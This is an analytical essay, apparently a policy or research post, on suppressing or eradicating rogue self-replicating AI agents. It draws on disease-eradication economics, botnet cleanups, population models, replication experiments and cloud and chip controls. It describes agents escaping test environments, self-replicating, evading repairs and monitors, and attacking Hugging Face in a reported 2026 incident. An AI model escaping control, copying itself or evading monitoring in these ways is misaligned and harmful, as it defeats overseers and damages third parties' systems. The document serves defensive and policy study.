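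Governments in the story set up teams to track the agents, but find too many to eliminate without closing most data centres, which would do too much damage to the economy. The agents rent cloud machines just as lawful customers do, so closing a data centre cuts off those customers too. Governments start building systems to monitor who is using computing power, and the leading AI companies help them hunt the agents. They target the most harmful agents first, many of which fail to hide their activity.

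By November 2026, 70 per cent of the agents in the scenario exist to earn money and 20 per cent carry out cyberwarfare. Another 7 per cent have miscellaneous goals, such as spreading a message. The remaining 3 per cent are destructive, including some that people told to end humanity. Defenders tolerate the other groups and concentrate on this one, which keeps it small but never eliminates it. Some of its members are too hard to find, and others keep joining from the tolerated groups, for example after retraining themselves to remove their ethical limits and accidentally picking up harmful tendencies.

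In 2027 many countries make it a crime to pay or assist a rogue agent, and cloud companies must run thorough know-your-customer checks. The companies object because they earn a lot from selling computing power to the agents. Many agents get past the checks by hacking, using stolen identities or paying people to help. A few countries welcome the extra labour.

Many of the money-making agents still send their earnings to whoever launched them, and the cyberwarfare agents start out with state resources. Ånestrand counts both kinds as rogue because nobody can control them any more. The people and governments who benefit from the agents would still have reasons to protect them, so a population might survive even where defenders were technically able to remove it.

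### What the last copies cost

Suppose ten thousand copies are running, and each sweep of the internet costs $9 million and finds 90 per cent of the copies that are left. The first sweep removes 9,000 copies at $1,000 each. The fourth removes nine at $1 million each and leaves one. These figures are invented, and the constant 90 per cent is generous to the defenders, since copies that survive three sweeps are probably better hidden than those already removed.

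Public health programmes have met the same problem. In 1986 an estimated 3.5 million people caught guinea worm, a parasite that spreads through drinking water, and by 2016 there were 25 reported cases. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* (Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues, 2017) reports that the cost per case was by then higher than ever before. The campaign had missed target dates in 1995, 2009 and 2015, at first for lack of money and later because of armed conflict and an unexpected route of infection through dogs in Chad. For polio, *The economics of malaria control and elimination* puts the cost of completing eradication at about $18 million for each case averted, in a year with 27 recorded cases.

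Most of the benefit of eradicating a disease comes from no longer having to vaccinate against it, so spending even $18 million to prevent one case can be justified. Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, calls this saving a "dividend". The smallpox campaign received about $100 million in international funding over roughly ten years, and its success has been worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world since. Barrett puts the ratio of benefit to cost at about 450 to 1.

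This reasoning counts against permanent, intensive suppression. A country that already vaccinates almost everybody could end both the disease and the expense of vaccination with a little more effort, so it makes no sense to stop just short. *Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) shows formally that where eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, and never a high rate held for ever.

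A simple version of the comparison for rogue agents is that an eradication campaign is worth its price if

E < p × (s + h − m) / r

An eradication campaign is worth its extra cost E if E < p(s + h − m)/r, where p is its chance of success, s is the yearly cost of suppression, h is the yearly harm from the tolerated agents, and m is what defenders must still spend each year after they have won. Dividing by the discount rate r turns an endless yearly saving into a present value. Suppose suppression and harm together cost $2 billion a year, the campaign has an even chance of working, and r is 3 per cent. It would be worth spending up to about $33 billion extra on the campaign if all spending could stop afterwards, but only about $3.3 billion if defenders still had to spend $1.8 billion a year.

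Rogue agents differ most from smallpox in the size of m. Open weights would still be in circulation after the last rogue agent had disappeared, so cloud companies would have to keep checking customers and watching for intruders. This would remove most of the dividend, making suppression the sensible choice even if eradication were possible. Eradication makes more sense for a population built on weights that never became public, because deleting the last copy would remove the means of restarting it.

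Defenders would also need to know when they had finished. The World Health Organization certifies a country as free of guinea worm only after at least three years of active searching without a local case. This test is reasonable because the worm emerges about a year after infection, so a hidden chain of infection should show up within three years. A dormant copy of an AI agent need not become active on any schedule and could stay on a disk for ten years.

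Barrett points out that eradicating a disease can be worthwhile when it first emerges but not once it is established, because a campaign has to reach far fewer people at the start. If the same is true of rogue agents, governments that hesitate during the first few months could end up having to suppress them permanently.

Another possibility is to suppress now and eradicate later. *Global Eradication of Lymphatic Filariasis* compares trying to eradicate a disease caused by parasitic worms immediately with controlling it and keeping the option to switch to eradication when technology or knowledge improves. For rogue agents, this would mean keeping the population down until someone had built reliable tools for finding the remaining agents. However, easing off too soon is dangerous. *Towards the endgame and beyond* reports that the cattle disease rinderpest and foot-and-mouth disease both came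 back after vaccination stopped prematurely.

### Conficker after six years

There is good long-run data on the attempt to clean up Conficker, a worm that first appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. Each day, every infected machine tried to contact 250 new web domains generated by a formula, and the worm's makers needed to register only one of them to send it new instructions. A group of companies and researchers worked out the formula, took over or blocked the domains, and directed the traffic to a sinkhole, a set of servers that logs every machine trying to make contact. The makers regained control of some of the infected machines twice in 2009 but eventually abandoned them.

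Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how fast 62 countries got rid of the worm. Counting infected machines was difficult because German internet users typically got a new address every day, while Dutch users could keep one for months. A weekly count of addresses would have made Germany look far more infected than it was, so the researchers used hourly counts to reduce the distortion.

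Infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a nearly constant share each week. In the median country the number after t weeks was

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−0.009t)

where N₀ is the number at the peak. That is a fall of 37 per cent a year. The slowest countries managed about 23 per cent and the fastest more than 50. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years, and at the median rate a million would take about thirty years to shrink to one. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it lived on, which suggests that people with infected computers were slower than average to replace them.

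Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to deal with infections like this. The centres collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers so they could warn customers, and offered help with removal. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with centres had slower growth, lower peaks or faster cleanup. A difference in cleanup speed as large as the one they saw could easily have come from chance (p = 0.54), though with so few centres to compare, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

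The centres were right to concentrate on home internet providers' networks, where most of the infected machines were. Asghari and colleagues think some providers may have ignored the warnings because a botnet that no one controlled seemed harmless. Two North American providers that did contact customers said that some ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected. Finland, which had run a notification and cleanup system since 2005, did better and had low infection rates for years.

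The study fits the middle view well as an account of how people behave. Cutting the worm off from its makers removed most of the danger, and afterwards few people had a reason to pay to clean up the rest. It is weaker evidence that the last million machines could not be cleaned, because hardly anyone made a determined attempt to clean them. Those machines were also less harmless than they looked. About 15 per cent of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more serious threat at the time, also appeared in Conficker's logs, although the overlap was only 6 per cent when the researchers compared the two lists day by day.

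Mozi is a closer parallel to a rogue population, since it keeps spreading with nobody in charge. This botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices has no central server, because each infected device passes the program on to others. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its makers or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found about 12,500 infected devices a day nearly two years later. Earlier studies had found daily averages of 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. Unlike Conficker, which shrank steadily, Mozi seems to have persisted by infecting new devices through the same old flaws. However, its program is small enough to run on a household router without the owner noticing, while a rogue agent that needs gigabytes of memory could run on fewer devices.

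### Why a tolerable population might not stay tolerable

Conficker stopped changing when its makers left, and the decline that Asghari and colleagues measured came after that. Before then, the makers had released several new versions, each of which made the defenders' work harder. One raised the number of domains it generated each day from 250 to 50,000. Mozi has also relied on a consistent set of old flaws. We can learn little from either case about a population that can improve while defenders leave it alone, and this is the most serious objection to the middle view.

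Rogue agents could each become more dangerous, without growing in number or doing any research of their own, by switching to a better model whenever a company releases its weights or someone steals them. In Ånestrand's scenario, the weights of Agent-2, an advanced American model, leak in early 2027, and it quickly replaces most of the older agents. The new agents can defeat many controls designed for weaker models. A terrorist group also starts using Agent-2 to develop a biological weapon.

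Defenders would also get better models, and would usually get the best ones before the agents did. But they would still have to replace their methods across thousands of companies each time models improved, while the agents would need only one weak supplier.

Targeting the most harmful agents first also affects which ones survive. Agents that leave people alone attract less attention, so the population could become more peaceful over time. Agents that do harm and hide it well would survive too, and defenders might not be able to tell them from the peaceful ones. Some tolerated agents might become politically difficult to remove. In the scenario, several hundred thousand of them support a movement for AI rights, alongside a few million human activists, and 20 per cent of people tell pollsters that AIs should have legal rights.

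Suppression doesn't last in the scenario either. In October 2027 a much stronger system, Agent-4, escapes from its developer and starts building a successor. The United States and China then cooperate on secure hardware meant to deny rogue AIs computing power, and the successor negotiates a settlement that gives it territory in space. Ånestrand's story therefore supports the middle view only for the first year or so.

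### What a tolerable level would measure

A government that chose suppression would have to decide how much rogue activity it could accept. The number of running copies may be a poor measure of this, because a thousand copies of a weak model may matter less than one copy of a strong one. According to a reply under *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, apparently by Ånestrand, the size of Agent-2 limits the population to a few million copies at most. A smaller model of the same ability would raise that limit on the same hardware.

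Measuring the hardware the agents control would avoid part of this problem, because hardware limits how much work they can do. METR (2024) instead measures the possible size of a rogue population in "human-equivalents", which compare the agents with a human workforce, and sees no decisive barrier to thousands or millions of them. This measure is closer to what people worry about, but the figure would have to rise whenever the models improved, even if the agents acquired no new machines.

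Money is easier to observe than either, at least where it passes through banks or exchanges. It would be a good measure of agents that aim to earn money, but a poor measure of destructive agents that run on stolen machines and spend nothing.

The public would care most about harm, but harm can appear too late to be a useful measure of suppression. The terrorist group in the scenario needs several months to develop its pathogen, and its project would cause no recorded damage during that time. A low level of harm could mean that the agents were under control or that a few of them were still preparing.

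A sensible limit would probably combine how much hardware the agents hold with how capable the best model they can run is, and use recorded harm as a check. Governments would have to allow less hardware whenever a stronger model became available. They would also need to estimate how much hardware the agents hold, which could be harder than counting Conficker infections. Machines infected with Conficker contacted the sinkhole because the worm's makers had programmed them to call in every day, whereas rogue agents would not need to contact a server that investigators could monitor.

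## Whether the population grows faster than defenders respond

Eradicating a rogue population depends partly on whether people can shut agents down faster than the agents copy themselves. Biologists describe small populations with models of births and deaths, and the same mathematics works for copies of a program. Nobody has measured a rogue population, so the calculations below use illustrative inputs. The results show which quantities matter and by how much, but they are not forecasts.

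### Growth before anyone responds

Suppose ten copies are running and nobody has noticed them. If their number doubles every T days, then after t days there are

N(t) = 10 × 2^(t/T)

| Days before anyone responds | Copies, doubling every week | Copies, doubling every two days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 14 |
| 10 | 27 | 320 |
| 30 | 195 | about 328,000 |

With weekly doubling, defenders could waste a month and still investigate the copies one by one. With doubling every two days, they couldn't.

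The population probably wouldn't reach 328,000 on that schedule, because each copy needs a machine that can run it. Growth would slow as the agents used up the machines that are easy to rent or break into. For a fast-growing population, the doubling time determines how long defenders have before it nears the limit set by hardware.

### Copying against removal

Let b be the copying rate, the number of new copies that an average running copy makes in a day, and let d be the removal rate. Starting from N₀ copies, the expected number after t days is

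N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

The number of copies falls only if the removal rate, d, is larger than the copying rate, b. At a copying rate of 0.10 a day, the population doubles about once a week if nobody interferes. If defenders then remove copies at a rate of 0.15 a day, 195 copies take about 105 days to fall to one. If the agents could not copy themselves, the same removal rate would take 35 days. Lowering b helps as much as raising d by the same amount, so defenders can also shorten a campaign by repairing the flaws that agents exploit, even if they don't find copies any faster.

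Equivalently, the population shrinks if defenders can remove half of any group of copies in less time than that group would take to double. They have seven days to do this if the population doubles weekly, and two days if it doubles every two days.

Both rates would change during a real campaign. Agents would run out of machines that are easy to compromise, which would lower b, and defenders would learn what to look for, which would raise d. But the surviving copies would tend to be better hidden, which would lower d.

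### Chance in a small population

If b is larger than d, the population grows on average, but a small one can still die out by luck. Let q be the chance that a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. Either defenders remove the copy before it reproduces, with probability d/(b + d), or it copies itself first, with probability b/(b + d). In the second case two lines have to die out instead of one, so

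q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d)

The solution below 1 is q = d/b. If what happens to one copy has no bearing on the others, the chance that a population of n copies dies out is

(d/b)^n

If defenders remove copies at 80 per cent of the rate at which agents make them, a single copy and all its descendants have an 80 per cent chance of dying out. For ten copies the chance is about 11 per cent, and for fifty it is about 0.001 per cent. A response too weak to shrink a large population can still eliminate a very small one, so defenders have good reason to act on the first few copies even with crude tools.

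Copies of the same model would not be fully independent. They may share a weakness, in which case the formula understates defenders' chances. If defenders have a 10 per cent chance of finding a weakness that halts every copy, the population has at least a 10 per cent chance of dying out, whether it has fifty copies or fifty thousand. Copies can also help one another, in which case the formula overstates defenders' chances. If one copy works out how defenders found another and warns the rest, the whole group becomes harder to remove.

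### Sweeps, hidden copies and new releases

In the earlier example, four sweeps that each found 90 per cent of the remaining copies cut the population from 10,000 to one, but this assumed that no copies were made between sweeps. If the population doubles weekly and the sweeps are a week apart, eight copies survive the fourth sweep. If the sweeps are a month apart, the population grows nearly twentyfold between them, which more than cancels each tenfold reduction. At this growth rate, sweeps this thorough have to be less than 23 days apart to shrink the population.

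The 90 per cent figure also assumes that every copy is equally likely to be found in each round. Suppose 1 per cent of the copies are on machines that the sweeps miss every time. Then 100 of the 10,000 would remain after four rounds, and more rounds would not remove them. Once the sweeps stopped, those 100 copies, doubling weekly, could grow back to 10,000 in about 46 days.

Defenders would have trouble noticing hidden copies by counting removals, because the count would show nearly the same steep decline with or without them. With no copying between rounds, the four sweeps find 9,000, 900, 90 and 9 copies if none are hidden, and about 8,910, 891, 89 and 9 if 100 are hidden.

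New releases can also keep a population going. If people release m new rogue copies a day and d is larger than b, the population settles at an average of

m/(d − b)

With one release a day, b at 0.10 and d at 0.15, the model predicts an average of about 20 copies. If the removal rate, d, falls to 0.11, the average rises to 100. If d is 0.15 but there is only one release every hundred days, the average is 0.2, and the model predicts that no copies are running about 90 per cent of the time. That would look like a series of small outbreaks, each of which defenders eradicate. A dormant copy that starts up again has the same effect as a new release.

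### How fast agents copied themselves in experiments

Two experiments from 2026 give some evidence about the copying rate. Both took place in laboratory networks where nobody was defending the machines.

In the Palisade test of May 2026, Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts and the 122-billion-parameter version in 9 of 47. Claude Opus 4.6, which was also copying the larger Qwen model, succeeded in 29 of 36. When replicas of the larger Qwen model became the attackers, their success rate was 9 per cent against a second target and 6 per cent at the third stage. The targets had different weaknesses, so the lower rates don't show that copies of copies get worse.

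The run across four countries produced three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers had lined up one target for each replica, so the chain grew by one machine at a time. If every agent had instead kept copying itself at that pace, one agent would have become more than a million in 18 hours.

The success rate was lower in the third stage, where 421 runs, including refusals, produced six working replicas. At that rate, an agent that tried one suitable machine an hour would make about 0.34 copies a day, and the population would double roughly every two days. This still assumes an endless supply of suitable machines. The targets in the experiment each had one simple, deliberate flaw and stored login details that gave access to the whole machine. They had no firewall for web traffic, no intrusion detection and no limit on repeated requests. The experiment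 shows that copying is quick, so the copying rate outside a laboratory probably depends more on how long agents take to find the next machine.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm that had to find its own targets, though only within a small, isolated network of 33 virtual machines. In each of 15 trials, the researchers released the worm into the network from one machine and left it alone for seven days. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and started functioning copies of itself on 20.4, or 61.8 per cent of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations.

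Only 44 per cent of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and the failures were mostly due to faulty code written by the model. The worm made up for these failures by having other copies try different approaches on the same machine. Copies also shared any passwords they found, so they were not independent of one another.

The number of copies grew roughly linearly at first, then more slowly as only the difficult machines remained. If each copy had kept reproducing at the same rate, growth would have accelerated early on. The population went from one copy to about 21 in a week, an average doubling time of 1.6 days, but projecting that average into a second week would be a mistake.

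The conditions mostly favoured the worm. Every target had at least one flaw that it could exploit, and the researchers gave it special tools for copying itself, which worked on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. In the main runs, all the copies used a model running on a shared pool of chips, so these runs did not test whether the worm could set up its model on a captured machine. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the timings optimistic. In a separate test with chips attached to the target machines, the full process worked in 22 of 32 attempts. However, the model was not among the best available, and the researchers deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect or remove.

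Older worms such as WannaCry, which spread in 2017, relied on a fixed set of flaws, so operators could stop them by patching those flaws. The AI worm also read public descriptions of flaws published after its model was trained, and it exploited them in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching one flaw would therefore slow its copying less than it would slow an older worm's. The AI worm's design also lets surviving copies reinfect machines that defenders have cleaned. If that happened in practice, the number of machines cleaned each day would overstate how fast defenders were removing the worm.

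### How fast defenders have reacted

Companies usually take much longer to notice an intruder than these agents took to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days, from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. If defenders took ten days to remove half of a group of copies, d would be about 0.07 a day, and any population that doubled in less than ten days would grow faster than defenders could remove it. The comparison is rough because most of those intruders were people trying to hide, whereas a replicating agent moves very large files and might be noticed sooner. Defenders would also still have to remove the agent after noticing it.

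In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), David Moore and colleagues simulated outbreaks of computer worms and compared two ways of blocking them. Blocking the addresses of infected machines required a very fast reaction, because the list was out of date as soon as the worm reached another machine. Filtering out traffic that matched the worm gave defenders more time, because one signature worked against every copy, but against a fast worm they still had only minutes or hours. Agents that have to move gigabytes of weights would spread more slowly than those worms, which were tiny programs. But they would also be harder to block with one signature if their copies differed.

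Controlling the model does not guarantee a fast response either. After Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, it spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People directed the campaign, and it depended on a service Anthropic ran, so in those respects it resembled the easier case of API-dependent agents.

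### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI still had the power to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but records of the incident show in unusual detail how long people took to notice agents acting without permission, identify whose they were and shut them down. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August, and times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
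|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
| 5–6 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal software store. They take it offline and rebuild it. |
| 8 July | Agents get round the repairs, reach the internet and set up a new message board. |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's production machines. |
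| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual use of internal accounts. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
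| 23 July | OpenAI's teams report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version of the model still running and shuts it down. |

Fortune (2026) puts the start of the attack on 9 July. The dates differ mostly because the sources define the start differently. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down Hugging Face's own timeline, and its count of actions for 9 July covers the agents' escape from their test environment, two days before they ran commands on Hugging Face's machines.

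OpenAI's agents had internet access for more than eleven days before the alert of 19 July. Responders then took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. During those hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. At Hugging Face, they had gone from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

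Hugging Face reacted faster, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack and that AI tools reconstructed the events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. The timeline contains roughly 17,600 actions, so many that reconstructing events by hand would have been difficult. Fortune reports that most of them failed. On 11 July alone there were 7,677, or about five a minute.

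Finding out whose agents they were took longer, and neither company could have done it alone. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. A truly rogue population would have no operator who could compare records, and identifying it would not give anyone a way to switch it off.

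METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for its tests, and some found the board and joined in. More joined as OpenAI started further batches on 10 and 11 July. The agents had not copied themselves, so in the model's terms the growth came from new releases. The decline is hard to interpret because many agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. The incident therefore gives useful response times but no reliable value for b or d.

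The OpenAI incident shows that a clean-up can miss things even when one company owns the machines. The agents regained internet access about two days after OpenAI rebuilt the software store. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. The version of the model that OpenAI found on 29 July had generated little traffic and had kept running for nine days after the company knew what had happened.

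OpenAI has since set itself much shorter limits. Its monitors examine the reasoning agents write out as they work, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Teams that receive an urgent alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Together the two steps allow about an hour, roughly as long as one replication took in the Palisade test. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

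On 27 June responders traced the suspicious scanning to an evaluation and let it continue. The new rule would expect them to pause the agents unless they could rule out a problem. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and they might do worse against something new. The rule also depends on being able to pause the agents. Defenders facing copies on thousands of other people's machines could receive an alert just as quickly but have no way to switch the copies off.

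### Whether there is a point of no return

The simple model supports the view that no particular number of copies makes a population permanent. Even a million copies eventually die out if d stays above b, while a population of a few dozen will almost certainly grow if b stays above d.

A threshold does appear if defenders can handle only a fixed number of cases. Suppose they can remove at most c copies a day, however many are running. The population then shrinks only while it is smaller than

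c/b

If defenders can remove 50 copies a day and b is 0.10, the threshold is 500. A population of 400 would be gone in about 16 days, while one of 600 would double in about 19. This is probably the most realistic form of the claim that a population can grow too big to stop, since investigators' time is limited. The threshold rises if defenders automate their work or if one cloud company can close a thousand accounts at once, and it falls if the agents learn to copy themselves faster. A population above the threshold would therefore be out of control for the time being, but not necessarily permanent.

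A rogue population would be permanent only if defenders could never change whatever sustained it. The agents might always copy themselves faster than anyone could remove them, some copies might stay out of reach of every search, or new releases might never stop. Defenders would have to estimate the rates of copying, removal and release to tell whether any of these was true.

Defenders could estimate the replication rate, b, from the logs of captured copies, if these recorded when each copy started and which copy made it. The estimate would be biased towards copies that are easy to catch. To estimate the removal rate, d, defenders would need to know how long each copy ran before someone shut it down. They would also have to allow for copies that are still running, because an average taken only over removed copies makes defenders look faster than they are. Records of which copy made which would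 also help them tell new releases from the descendants of old copies.

The hidden share is the hardest to measure. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and seeing how many turn up both times, and defenders could do the same with two different search methods. If one finds n₁ copies, the other finds n₂, and n₁₂ copies appear in both lists, the estimated total is

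n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

Suppose a search of network traffic finds 900 copies, a search of customer accounts at cloud companies finds 800, and 720 are on both lists. Defenders would estimate from this overlap that 1,000 copies exist, of which they have found 980. The method works only if a copy missed by one search is no more likely than any other copy to be missed by the second. An agent on a neglected home computer that sends little traffic and has no cloud account would escape both searches, so the estimate would leave out the copies that matter most. Dormant copies would not appear on either list, so even good measurements could show only that the number of running copies was falling towards zero.

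## Whether rogue agents could be denied computing power

Defenders who can't find every copy might still stop the hidden ones by denying them the machines they need to run on. Everyone who makes, houses or rents out machines would have to refuse to serve rogue agents. But suppliers can only refuse customers they recognise as rogue, and some machines have no supplier who could refuse.

### From the chip maker to the private owner

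| Stage | Who can see the customer | Who can stop the machine, and how fast | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Knows the first buyer, but seldom who rents the chip later | Cannot stop a chip it has sold; can refuse new orders, with an effect after months | A few designers supply almost all of it |
| Data-centre landlord | Knows the company that leases the space | Can cut power in minutes, usually to lawful users as well | Overlaps with the owners below |
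| Large cloud company | Has the account, payment details and network addresses | Can suspend an account within minutes of deciding to | Five companies own 71 per cent, some of it for their own use |
| Small GPU-rental firm | Has similar records, sometimes after lighter checks | Can also act within minutes | Part of the other 29 per cent |
| Peer-to-peer marketplace | The marketplace has an account; the machine's owner knows little | Either can end the rental within minutes | Part of the other 29 per cent, plus some gaming computers |
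| Private machine | Has no customer, only an owner | The owner, as soon as they notice, which may take months | Very many machines, each fairly weak |

Stopping a machine is quick at nearly every stage, and most of the delay comes from working out which machine to stop. Acting at some stages would also shut down more unrelated machines than acting at others. In April 2026 a Malaysian landlord ended its contract with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that is under investigation for suspected chip smuggling and denies wrongdoing, and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That much power can run tens of thousands of AI chips. A landlord who ended a contract to remove one rogue agent would also cut off everyone else in the building.

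A cloud company can be much more precise, because it can close one account and leave the rest alone. The smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, often called neoclouds, can do the same. On a peer-to-peer marketplace, people rent out their spare machines to strangers by the hour. Some of these marketplaces use cryptocurrency for payments and have no central company that could close an account, although each owner can unplug their own machine.

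### Identity checks for cloud customers

The most developed plan for telling customers apart is KYC, the duty to establish who a customer is before serving them. BIS, the bureau of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls, proposed such a duty for American cloud companies in January 2024, pointing out that other industries already had similar ones. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text, which works as follows:

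1. The cloud company establishes whether the customer is a US person, along with anyone who controls the customer or owns at least a quarter of it. If they all are, the rule requires nothing more.
2. A foreign customer gives a name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number. The company also records the internet addresses from which the customer logs in.
3. The company verifies the customer's identity before opening the account, using documents, other evidence or both.
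4. If it can't form a reasonable belief about who the customer is, it follows written procedures for refusing the account, restricting it, watching it more closely or closing it.
5. It keeps the records for at least two years after the account closes or was last used.

Foreign firms that resell American cloud services would have to do the same. Investigators might find the records more useful than the refusals, because if they caught one rogue agent, they could search for other accounts with the same payment details or login addresses.

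The exemption for US persons is a serious gap, since a rogue agent has no nationality and could claim whichever nationality brings the fewest checks. The company would have to use reasonable diligence to test the claim, but an agent that passed with a forged or borrowed American identity would avoid the rest of the procedure. An agent could also take over an account that a real customer opened years ago, or break into a machine without becoming a customer.

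The proposal also contained a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models. It defined training as a process in which a model learns from data, so a rogue agent that only ran a finished model would not trigger that duty, however many copies it started.

Companies and policy groups raised other objections. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but argued that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports that other commenters warned that honest AI developers would move to foreign cloud companies to avoid the checks. A rogue agent could move more easily than a developer, since the 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade test takes about 16 minutes to transfer over a connection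 of one gigabit a second.

Akin Gump, a law firm, expected the government to finalize the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists it as proposed.

Some laws elsewhere already deal with parts of the problem. Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to obtain users' real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration. The European Union's NIS2 directive gives cloud companies security duties, though its identity verification rules apply to domain name holders.

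### American rules aimed at China

The United States has made more progress with rules to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. Those companies could not buy the best American chips but could rent them in data centres elsewhere. BIS had told companies that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller sends the user no goods, software or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate such rentals, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

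BIS then acted without it. Its new rule took effect on 19 November and gives some existing data centres 90 days to obtain licences, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates the threshold at 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

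To show that it lacks such knowledge, the exporter must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter has that knowledge. This gives foreign data centres a strong commercial reason to keep records of who rents from them, and those records could help investigators looking for rogue agents.

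However, the rule is a weak direct barrier to rogue agents. An agent that needs two H100s would rent a quarter of one server, far below the threshold of 95 servers. Its use would count only if it appeared to belong to a company from one of the listed countries. National Law Review points out that the rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States.

The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not have a secure legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to restrict such access. A court might therefore doubt that BIS already had them. Congress may settle the matter with another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which includes provisions on remote access by Chinese AI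 firms. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add that bill and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Neither was yet law.

A separate rule in the Federal Register makes know-your-customer (KYC) checks a condition of some chip sales to China, requiring the recipient to screen its users and prevent unauthorised remote access. But Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has stopped selling the most advanced chip it could export to China under licence, so the condition may not affect many new machines.

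### Checking where a chip is

A location check can use the time a chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the sender, in kilometres, is at most

d = 200 × t / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check also requires each chip to hold a secret key, so that a different machine nearby can't answer in its place.

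The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to have some way to detect whether chips sent abroad are diverted to countries such as China. Location signals are the strictest option, but inspections or company statements could also satisfy the bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version that a House committee approved 42–0 in March would not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

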